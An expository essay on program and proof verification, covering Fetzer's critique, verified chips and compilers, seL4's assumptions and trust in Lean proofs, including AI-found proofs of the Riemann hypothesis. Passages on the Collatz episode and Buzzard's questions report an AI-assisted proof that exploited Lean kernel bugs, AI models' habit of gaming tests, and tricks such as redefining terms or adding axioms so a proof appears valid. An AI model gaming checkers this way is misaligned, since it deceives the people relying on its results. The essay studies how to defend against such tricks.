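The philosopher James Fetzer thought that De Millo and colleagues were right to reject program verification but had given the wrong reason. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, argued that the phrase "program verification" trades on an ambiguity. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it. A program is a causal model of that structure, and its effects depend on a physical machine. The argument goes roughly as follows:

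1. A deductive proof can give certainty only about abstract things.
2. A running program is a physical process.
3. People learn how physical processes behave from experience, which does not give certainty.
4. So no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

In *Program and Code*, Hähnle suggests using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for the thing that creates signals in a computer. In these terms, Fetzer's point is that people prove things about programs but run code.

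Fetzer's main target was Hoare, who had called programming "an exact science" in 1969 because, in principle, all the consequences of executing a program could be deduced from its text. The logician Jon Barwise quoted this passage in an article on the controversy, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989). The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out in a letter that the quotation was missing the phrase "in any given environment", which Hoare had used to qualify "executing". Barwise replied that "environment" is ambiguous too. If it means the physical surroundings of a real computer, Fetzer is right that the proof is impossible. If it means a mathematical description of those surroundings, the proof is possible but only as useful as the description is accurate.

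In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said he was attacking a straw man, because verification researchers did not claim to provide an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that he had not called verification useless, but objected to people pursuing it in the false belief that it could guarantee a program's performance.

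The straw man charge was only partly fair. McCarthy, defending verification, wrote that its goal was "to eliminate testing the program on cases", which is close to the belief Fetzer was attacking. But McCarthy went on to list ways a verified program could still fail: the machine might break, the manual might misdescribe the machine, the compiler or the verifier might have a fault, or the specification might not describe what the customer wanted.

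### Theorems about planets and aeroplanes

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that proofs about programs work like theorems in physics. Physicists prove theorems about a mathematical description of the planets, then compare the predictions with observations. They don't claim that logic alone determines a planet's path. A proof about a program is likewise about a description of the computer, which leaves things out and often includes assumptions that everyone knows to be false, such as that the hardware never fails or overheats. Paulson thinks people have to address each assumption somehow, though not necessarily with a proof. On this view, Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing.

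Testing also has a weakness, because a program that passes its tests can still fail on an untested input. Paulson notes that a driver who has tried a car on ordinary roads can predict fairly well how it will handle a steep climb, whereas a computer is more like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A proof can cover every input, including those nobody thought to test, as long as the description of the machine is right.

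Barwise thought mathematical descriptions of computers were better than most in applied mathematics, because people build computers and understand how they work. He reported that the researchers Bevier, Smith and Young, replying to Fetzer, admitted that a physical logic gate does not always behave like the corresponding function in logic. They thought the gap was small enough not to matter, and that anyone who denied any connection between the two would have to deny that physics is possible.

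The world around the computer is harder to describe. McCarthy imagined a program that controls landings at an airport. One specification might require the program to clear an aeroplane to land only after the previous one has left the runway. People can prove this from the program's text and the rules of its language. Another might require that aeroplanes land safely, which also depends on working sensors, clear radio links and pilots who follow instructions. A proof of safe landings would need a theory of pilots and aeroplanes, and would be only as reliable as that theory.

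Ladkin answered Fetzer more directly, with a counterexample. Verification compares a program with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", a single step of logic proves that the program meets it, so verification is possible in at least some cases. For example, the specification for the park gate might be "the gate is open or it is not open". Every program meets this on every machine, even a broken one.

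This refutes the claim that no verification is possible, but it doesn't help the park council, because a specification that rules nothing out guarantees nothing. If the council instead requires the gate to stay shut for trucks, a broken motor could still open it for one. Ladkin knew that a program can meet a bad specification, and said that people also need to check that the specification is correct.

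In 1990, Dudley wrote that "essentially everyone agrees" on part of Fetzer's point, which is that nobody can prove, in the strict mathematical sense, that a physical computer will execute a program correctly. People who verify systems accept this but dispute that it makes the proofs pointless. Whether it does depends on how often verified systems fail, and why.

### A chip sold as verified

Avra Cohn, a researcher at Cambridge, worked on proofs about Viper, a microprocessor that the British Ministry of Defence had designed for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants. Viper was already on the market as a verified chip. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn explains how little the word "verified" conveyed.

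Viper's designers described it at several levels of detail. The top level specified how each instruction changes the memory and the main registers (small stores inside the processor). Cohn proved that the next level down agreed with the top one. But both levels used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not need to cover how that unit worked. Cohn also worked out the behaviour of a third description, which included the arithmetic, but for practical reasons did not finish comparing it with the top level. None of the proofs covered transistors, electrical effects or circuit layout, where Cohn thought unsuspected errors were particularly likely.

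Cohn found minor errors in the top two descriptions but saw no sign of them in the chips, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different design documents. Even a perfect proof about those descriptions would therefore not have held for the chips that were made.

Cohn also made a mistake herself, swapping the names of two lines when she translated a diagram of the third level into logic. The faulty version gave plausible results, and she found the error only later, through an unsystematic inspection. No proof could have ruled out this kind of mistake in advance, because a diagram is not a formal text.

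### Random tests of a verified compiler

CompCert's proof covers the main stages of translating C into machine instructions. It guarantees that any code the compiler produces behaves as the C program should. John Regehr and his colleagues at the University of Utah tested this with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. These programs avoid undefined behaviour, so compilers that use the same integer sizes should produce code that gives the same answers. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the answers. When they differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

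By 2011, they had reported 325 bugs to the developers of eleven compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used. They found bugs in every compiler they tested, and CompCert was no exception. In one case, it miscompiled this expression:

```
-1 <= (1 && x)
```

C treats this comparison as signed. The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so −1 is smaller and the answer should be 1, which is how C represents "true". CompCert produced code that gave 0, as an unsigned comparison would, because −1 would become 4,294,967,295. This bug and five others like it were in a part of CompCert that the proof did not cover, and its main developer responded by extending the proof.

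Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One type of instruction has only 16 bits for a memory offset, and the description left out this limit. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction with an offset of −44,432, which does not fit. The developers had relied on the assembler, the program that runs next, to reject offsets that were too large, and it did. This is the type of failure Fetzer's argument would lead one to expect, since the formal description did not match the machine.

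The verified part of the compiler did much better. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes the researchers' conclusion that "the middle-end bugs we found in all other compilers are absent". The middle end rearranges a program to make it faster. Csmith ran for about six years of processor time without finding any wrong results from the version of CompCert then under development. A reply to Regehr's post *Trust, But Verify* says Csmith later found several "nasty missing cases" after CompCert's developers added a larger type of integer. In those cases, the compiler stopped with an internal error instead of producing a faulty program.

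### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In a distributed system, several computers cooperate, for example by keeping copies of the same data so that the service survives if one fails. The computers follow a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, which is hard to get right because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs.

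| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A repeated message replaced new data with old |
| Specifications | 2 | Nothing required the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Protocols | 0 | |

Most of the connecting code's bugs came from false assumptions about its surroundings. Verdi's server crashed when the operating system delivered only part of a client's request, because the code required the whole request to arrive at once. A client could also hide a second command inside the name of a piece of data, and the server would treat it as a separate instruction. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but Chapar sent updates between computers using UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages.

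Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs. They also analysed known bugs in unverified distributed systems and found that even mature ones had many protocol faults. So the proofs seem to have removed the faults they covered. The parts where the bugs did occur were small, typically a few hundred lines of code, which makes them practical to test. The researchers built tests that detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

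The three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs is a small sample. The researchers may also have missed others. But Csmith's results fit the same pattern, with faults outside the proof or in its description of the machine.

A proof about a protocol protects a system less than a proof about the system's code. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification, but many programmers have implemented it without proving their code correct. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* (Antithesis, 2026) describes bugs in such implementations. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in finding bugs, but it thinks there would be far more of them if the programmers had started without a formal specification.

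### What seL4 takes for granted

The developers of seL4 publish a list of what its proofs assume. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes these items:

| Subject | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 handwritten lines on ARM processors are correct |
| Start-up code | About 1,200 lines leave the system in the right initial state |
| Hardware | Nobody has tampered with it, and it behaves as the formal description predicts |
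| Caches and address translation | The code that manages them is correct |
| Other devices | None of them overwrites the kernel's memory |
| Secrets | They can leak only through channels in the formal description |

The last assumption applies only to the proof that secrets do not leak, and the developers know it is false. Someone may be able to learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes, and the proof does not cover timing.

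The developers used to assume that the compiler translated seL4 correctly. On some processors, automatic tools now prove that the machine code matches the C code, so they would detect a compiler bug like those Csmith found.

The developers say that such a list is useful because people can examine a few specific assumptions instead of many thousands of lines of code. Other groups have verified assembly code, which suggests that proof could eventually remove the assumption that the assembly code is correct. A proof can also establish that a driver uses its device safely. The assumption about hardware, however, will always need physical evidence. In the developers' example, if a cosmic ray changes a value in memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply.

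The people who work on seL4 also test the verified system. Gerwin Klein, one of them, told Paulson that the tests cover its speed, how it works with other software, and whether its functions do what users expect. Paulson interprets the evidence from seL4 and CompCert as showing that testers do not find bugs in the verified code itself.

### Memory that changes when nobody writes to it

Hardware can also depart from its description in a way that people can exploit. Proofs about programs normally assume that a value in memory stays the same until something writes a new one. Ordinary memory chips store values as electric charge in rows of cells. In many chips, repeatedly accessing one row can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and change the values there, an effect called RowHammer.

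Suppose that an operating system comes with a proof that one program can never write to another program's memory. On a vulnerable chip, a hostile program could change a value in the other program's memory by repeatedly accessing its own, without ever executing a forbidden write. The proof would still be valid for memory that behaves as described, but its conclusion would be false for this computer. Rereading the proof would not reveal the problem, because the mistake is in an assumption about the chip. Engineers can change the hardware to bring the assumption closer to true, or prove a weaker result that allows for the disturbance.

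Even the intended behaviour of hardware can be hard to establish. Modern chips combine many components, and Fiedler, Gruetter and Roscoe (2025) point out in *Sockeye* that chip manuals are written in English prose that is often incomplete or inaccurate. They designed a formal language for describing the hardware, the assumptions about its software and the desired security properties. Engineers can use such a description to check what follows from the manual, but they still have to test the chip to find out whether the manual is right about it.

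## Can a proof that no person has read be trusted?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that nobody would believe a 20,000-line proof that nobody had read. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. But a day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. They did so even though Lean had accepted a false proof about another famous problem four months earlier.

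### How to check a stranger's proof

A few lines of code can check a derivation in the three-symbol system with M, I and U. The result depends only on the derivation's contents, whether a logician, a random search or a cheat produced it.

Lean applies a richer set of rules in the same way. It treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof resembles what a compiler does when it rejects code that adds a number to a word. Finding proofs is hard, and people use large programs and AI models to do it. These don't have to be trustworthy, because a small trusted kernel checks the proofs they produce, as Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from MIT.

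Lean can also export a proof as a file that spells out every step, so people can recheck it with software that shares no code with Lean's kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing such software, says that amateurs could do it, though it is "not an afternoon project". The Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site, compares dozens of these checkers on tests that include faulty proofs, which a checker should reject.

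About half a century ago, Robin Milner, who later helped to define Standard ML, devised a different way to protect theorems. It uses an abstract type, a kind of data that only a few approved functions can create. For the three-symbol system, the type "theorem" would need three functions. One returns MI, one doubles a theorem, and one replaces three I's in a theorem with a U. Programmers can combine these functions freely but can't make a theorem any other way. If a program has MUI stored as a theorem, the rules must allow MUI, so the program doesn't need to keep the steps that produced it. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a teaching text, warns that neither design guarantees soundness. A mistake in one of Milner's approved functions could produce false theorems, just as a mistake in a kernel could let them through.

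The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs. It calls a proof honest if its author was trying to create a valid proof, even if it contains mistakes, and malicious if it exploits bugs or is meant to mislead the user. It treats AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious, so users run the strictest checks on them without having to decide whether each one is honest.

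### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that you can start with any positive whole number and always reach 1 by repeating one step: halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive testing has never found an exception.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI help. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

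A week later, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, attributed the failure to a missing check in the kernel (*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, 2026). The kernel did not examine one part of a certain kind of definition, so it could accept an ill-formed expression there. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement from which every other statement follows, and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. The old version of nanoda did examine the part that the kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, which Bailey's project had fixed a week before the report about Lean. The disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

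De Moura called this an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's underlying theory. If the logic were faulty, someone could reach a contradiction by applying its rules correctly. Here the rules forbade the step, but the program that applies them accepted it. A checker for the three-symbol system could have the same kind of bug. Suppose it looks only at the first and last of the three symbols that a U is about to replace. It would accept the step from MUIUI to MUU, because IUI begins and ends with an I. But MUU contains no I's, so the counting argument shows that the rules can never produce it.

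For the same reason, the Collatz episode does not show that people can reinterpret a formal proof. Gopinathan and the developers found the illegal step in Kumar's disproof, and the corrected kernel rejects it. Nobody had to argue about what the conjecture meant or whether the disproof was valid in some looser sense.

There is separate evidence that Lean's logic is sound. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that it is consistent if and only if a slightly extended version of ZFC is. The extension adds infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves the stronger result that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers is provable in Lean exactly when it is provable in the extended set theory. A contradiction in Lean's rules would therefore mean a contradiction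 in this set theory too, which would concern many people who don't use Lean.

### Should a kernel be smaller?

Paulson, who works on a rival proof assistant called Isabelle, thought the bug reflected a deeper problem with Lean's design. He argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog Machine Logic, that Lean's kernel does too much. It has built-in rules for inductive types, a general way of defining data such as lists and trees, and the bug was in the code for these rules. Isabelle constructs such definitions from a few basic principles, outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. Paulson borrowed Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what one wants has the advantages "of theft over honest toil". He admitted that constructing the definitions is hard work, and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

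He also thought that Milner's abstract type had made exported proofs unnecessary. They take up a lot of memory, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compared them to a spare car towed everywhere in case of a breakdown. On the day of the Collatz disproof, both the kernel and the independent checker failed.

Two days later, de Moura's report gave some evidence that independent checkers are useful. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped to search Lean's kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity and had found several more programming mistakes, all of which Nanoda caught. A deliberate search had found these bugs, so Paulson could still say that no independent checker had rescued a proof in ordinary use. Exported proofs have another advantage when the author is a stranger, because they are files that can be read without running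 the author's program. With Milner's design, the reader has to run that program to find out whether it produces a theorem, and must rely on the programming language to stop it from tampering with the protected data.

Paulson's criticism of large kernels is harder to answer, and Lean's developers seem to agree with part of it. They have begun to revise the logic to make checkers easier to write, and one of them, Arthur Adjedj, is working on simpler kernels.

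### A checker with a proof of its own

Another response to the bug is to prove that a checker never accepts a false theorem. Carneiro had been working on this for several years with lean4lean, a checker written in Lean. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports that the work had already uncovered one soundness bug. But lean4lean closely follows the official kernel, so it contained the Collatz bug too, and Carneiro had not yet reached the part of the proof that would have exposed it.

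Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, looked for a quicker way. On 30 July he asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simple set theory as it ran (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. His next checker, con-leche, instead has a single proof that covers everything it could accept.

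According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, some structure in set theory makes them all true. No structure makes "False" true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. This rules out programming mistakes like the one in the official kernel. Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

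The proof assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. Using Lean's official kernel to check the proof may also look circular, but this could hide a problem only if con-leche had a bug and an unknown bug in the official kernel let the false proof pass.

Fetzer's point about programs and machines also applies here. The proof is about con-leche's text, but people run a compiled version, and Lean's compiler might have faults. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. The two programs go through different compilers, which are unlikely to share a fault, so a proof that passes both probably did not pass because of a compiler fault.

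These precautions may be stricter than current AI models require. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. But the models are very good at finding such bugs when asked.

### Buzzard's four questions

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its AI models, and around 45% of them came with Lean code. Some people assumed that those papers must be correct. Others pointed to the kernel bug and to AI models' habit of gaming their tests, and concluded that the Lean code proved very little. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, thought both groups were wrong. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog, he listed four questions to ask before believing such a claim:

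1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Compiling a proof can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, in case it did something harmful, such as deleting his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough.

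Code can compile without proving what it appears to prove. A long file might redefine a key word so that a theorem named after a famous conjecture becomes trivial, or it might add the conjecture as an axiom. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Buzzard recommended a program called Comparator for checking such code. The user gives Comparator a short, trusted file that states the theorem without a proof, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator then checks whether the submitted code proves exactly that statement from those axioms. Its "paranoid" mode runs several kernels to guard against a bug in any one of them.

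Buzzard stressed that nobody had yet run all these tests on many of OpenAI's papers, though he had no reason to expect failures. Eight days after his post, Alpöge gave the Lean community a much larger proof to run the tests on.

### Seventeen million lines in a day

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis says that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2.

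Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a four-page note and the Lean code instead of a conventional paper, because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code proves five theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it to a family of related functions.

Checking whether the formal statement matched the informal one was easier than usual, because Mathlib included a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted. The definition is two lines long, but it relies on other Mathlib definitions, such as that of the zeta function.

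**Does the code compile?** On the day of the release, Andrew Sutherland of MIT reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules, or files of code, compiled without errors. He ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had helped to find the proof. But by the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

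To check that Alpöge's code proves the theorem as stated, the community wrote a separate file that contained Mathlib's statement and used none of his code. Comparator and a similar function in con-leche both confirmed that his theorem had the same statement. Sutherland found that his 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered a definition there. The five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One is a form of the axiom of choice, and the other two are technical rules about when Lean treats things as equal.

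**Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?** By 22:05 UTC on the day of the release, Sutherland had these results from four checkers:

| Checker | What it accepted | Time finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | All 175,187 compiled modules | About 18:17 |
| nanoda | The full exported proof | 19:05 |
| con-leche | The full exported proof | 21:19 |
| lean4lean | All 175,187 compiled modules | About 21:55 |

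Five modules reached lean4lean's limit on the number of steps and passed only when Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof, so Sutherland used a newer con-leche. Lean's kernel had not finished checking the exported file, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities reported in a statement that the kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers had all accepted the exported proof. The exported file contains no program to run, so hidden code in Alpöge's original could not have interfered with these checks.

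Lean's kernel and nanoda had also accepted the Collatz disproof, so their acceptance alone was not enough. Both had since received fixes for the bugs that the disproof exploited. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also have had to pass con-leche, whose own proof rules out such bugs, and checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted it after five hours.

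### "Proper mathematical justification"

Tanswell and Berg (2025) argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that proofs generated by language models can never provide "proper mathematical justification", however reliable the models become. They think neither human readers nor proof assistants can fix this.

In their view, mathematical justification requires more than reliability. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, can show that a huge number is almost certainly prime. Repeating the test can make the chance of error smaller than the chance of a mistake in an ordinary proof, but mathematicians still don't count the result as a proof.

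Tanswell and Berg then adapt Kripke's argument about rules. A language model learns from finitely many examples, so it may have picked up a deviant concept that nobody has noticed. It might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof. A human mathematician could in principle do the same, but people share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely diverge like this, whereas language models already make strange and unpredictable errors.

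Tanswell and Berg argue that asking people to check the proofs would not solve the problem, because it would make them what the writer Cory Doctorow calls "reverse centaurs", people who watch for mistakes while a machine does the creative work. People are bad at staying alert for rare errors, and they would get worse at it as the models improved. Mathematicians often check a proof by examining its overall plan and trusting the author with routine details, but a language model can get those details wrong in prose that sounds authoritative.

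This is a good reason to be wary of an AI-written proof in ordinary prose. But a kernel checks every line by the same rules, so it would reject 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1,389 regardless of which concept the model had learned.

Tanswell and Berg reply that the least reliable step is autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language by an AI model. The model might turn the theorem into something trivial, add an axiom or make the argument circular. Somebody would have to read the formal proof to find out, which would make them a reverse centaur again.

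Much of this does not apply to the Riemann proof. Alpöge released no informal proof that could have been mistranslated, and the statement came from Mathlib. Comparator would have detected a different statement or an extra axiom, and the kernels would have rejected a proof that assumed its own conclusion. Nobody had to read the 17 million lines to rule these problems out, but people did have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which experts had done before Alpöge's release.

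Tanswell and Berg are more convincing when they say that trust in such a proof is partly empirical. They draw on the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko, who made a similar point in 1979 about the four-colour theorem. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it by having a computer check a huge number of cases. Tymoczko argued that no mathematician had seen the whole proof, so the theorem depended on a kind of experiment. Confidence in the Riemann proof likewise depends on compilers and chips working correctly. But as Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied to Tymoczko in 1980, a long hand calculation also depends on an empirical assumption, that the person doing it made no mistakes.

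Requiring that one person be able to take in a whole proof would exclude a lot of accepted mathematics. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, has a proof that runs to thousands of pages across many papers. Tanswell and Berg note that even the mathematicians who worked on it believe it contains errors, though they expect these to be fixable.

These worries are about relying on proofs that nobody has read, whether a person or a language model wrote them. Before autoformalization, people wrote formal proofs by hand. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, has about 500,000 lines and took 20 years of human labour. If mathematicians had written Alpöge's 17 million lines by hand, the kernels would have run the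 same checks and readers would have had the same evidence.

Proofs written and read by humans can also be wrong. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on the draft. According to Torres, Vakil updated the post about eight hours later, after readers using AI models had reported problems in the proof.

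Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raises a different objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts. He writes that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He says he does not know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. Most people who believe the Riemann proof are indeed trusting Sutherland and the others who ran the checks. But this differs from trusting an expert's opinion, because anyone with a computer that has 64 processor threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche check in under four minutes.

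Rerunning the check would not satisfy Friedman, because he also wants to understand the proof. He thinks mathematicians develop their intuition by trying to refute their own ideas, and a certificate from Lean gives them no practice at this. Michael Rubinstein has started writing a readable account of the argument, with help from Claude and other AI models. The version of 22 November has 265 pages and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims. It does not fully prove any of these claims, so a reader still has to rely on the Lean code for them.

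## How can anyone tell whether a formal statement says what was meant?

When a kernel accepts a proof, people know that a particular formal statement follows from the axioms, but they still have to check whether it is the statement they care about. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, but usually someone has to translate a sentence of ordinary mathematics into a formal statement. The translation is faithful if it expresses what the sentence meant to its author. No rule of Lean determines this, so people have to compare the two texts and argue about them, much as lawyers argue about a statute.

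### What is a polyhedron?

Mathematicians had this problem long before they had proof assistants. In the 1750s, Leonhard Euler published a formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. According to the formula, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is always 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave a famous proof in the 1810s. But a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4.

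In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), the philosopher Imre Lakatos retold this history as a classroom argument. One pupil rescues the formula by declaring that the hollow cube is not a real polyhedron. Other pupils produce stranger solids, and he tightens his definition each time. Lakatos called this "monster-barring" and preferred to look for the step of the proof that fails for the exception. In his proof, Cauchy imagined removing one face and stretching the rest flat, as if it were rubber. This is impossible with the hollow cube because its inner surface is separate from its outer one, so the theorem should cover only solids that can be flattened this way.

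A proof assistant could not have settled the argument over Euler's formula in Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, because someone has to define "polyhedron" before it can check anything. The formula can be proved under a narrow definition and disproved under a broad one. Late in the book, a pupil translates the formula into algebra to prove it beyond doubt, but this raises the question of whether the translation is right.

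Waismann thought that mathematical concepts had no open texture. That may be true once mathematicians have defined a concept exactly, but people's earlier use of the word "polyhedron" did not settle whether a hollow cube was one.

### Arguing for a definition

The Church–Turing thesis also connects an informal idea, mechanical calculation, with a formal definition. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed a definition in 1936, and Turing's was based on what are now called Turing machines. Nobody can prove either definition correct inside a formal system, because the informal idea is not part of the system.

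Turing argued for his definition of computability by describing a clerk who works with pencil and paper. The clerk can distinguish only finitely many symbols, has only finitely many states of mind, and can take in only a few squares of the paper at a time, so a machine can imitate each step. Turing admitted that such arguments were "appeals to intuition". Other evidence is that Church's definition covers exactly the same functions as Turing's, and that in ninety years nobody has found a mechanical procedure that a Turing machine cannot carry out. The agreement between the two definitions would prove little by itself, since both could miss the same procedures, but Turing's analysis of the clerk gives a reason to think they don't.

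In a 1967 essay, Georg Kreisel argued that people can sometimes prove that a definition matches an informal idea, an approach he called informal rigour. His example was validity. A first-order sentence is valid if it is true whatever its non-logical words are about. Logicians have two formal substitutes for this idea: that the sentence is derivable from the rules of logic alone, and that it is true in every structure whose objects form a set. The second looks too narrow, because set theorists also talk about all sets at once, and in ZFC there is no set of all sets. Kreisel's argument has three steps:

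1. If a sentence is derivable, it is valid, because the rules preserve truth whatever the words are about.
2. If it is valid, it is true in every structure whose objects form a set, because the words could be about any of those structures.
3. If it is true in all those structures, it is derivable, by Gödel's completeness theorem.

The informal idea lies between two formal ones that coincide, so it must coincide with them too. Anyone who disagrees has to reject step 1 or step 2, and both are hard to deny. But the argument needs a theorem like Gödel's to show that the two formal ideas coincide, and mathematicians have no similar theorem for most informal ideas. The argument doesn't work for second-order logic, for example, because no system of rules for that logic is complete.

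### Two traps in Lean's natural numbers

Fermat's Last Theorem says that if *n* is at least 3, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ. On Xena, Buzzard gives a Lean statement that looks like this theorem but isn't:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Suppose Fermat's Last Theorem is written in Lean as "for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ is not *c*ⁿ." Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Adding the condition that *a*, *b* and *c* are greater than 0 fixes it. Some mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1, and under that convention the same statement in English is correct without the added condition.

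If a mistranslation makes a theorem false, anyone who tries to prove it will eventually notice the mistake. A mistranslation that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. Subtraction can cause this in Lean, where subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. The equation *x* − 5 = 0 has one solution in ordinary arithmetic, but six in Lean's natural numbers (0 through 5). Lean's kernel will therefore accept a proof that the equation has at least two solutions, even though that statement looks false.

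This is consistent, because the minus sign stands for a slightly different operation, which Lean's documentation defines exactly. People who want ordinary subtraction can use the integers instead. But a reader may wrongly assume that the minus sign has its usual meaning.

### A version of Erdős problem 124

A formal statement can match the words of a problem exactly and still miss what the author meant. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a Lean version of problem 124 from a website that collects questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nguyễn (2025) reported the proof on the Lean community's forum, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, and asked whether it was a big deal. Buzzard replied that an expert first had to confirm that the statement was correct and that nobody had already solved the problem.

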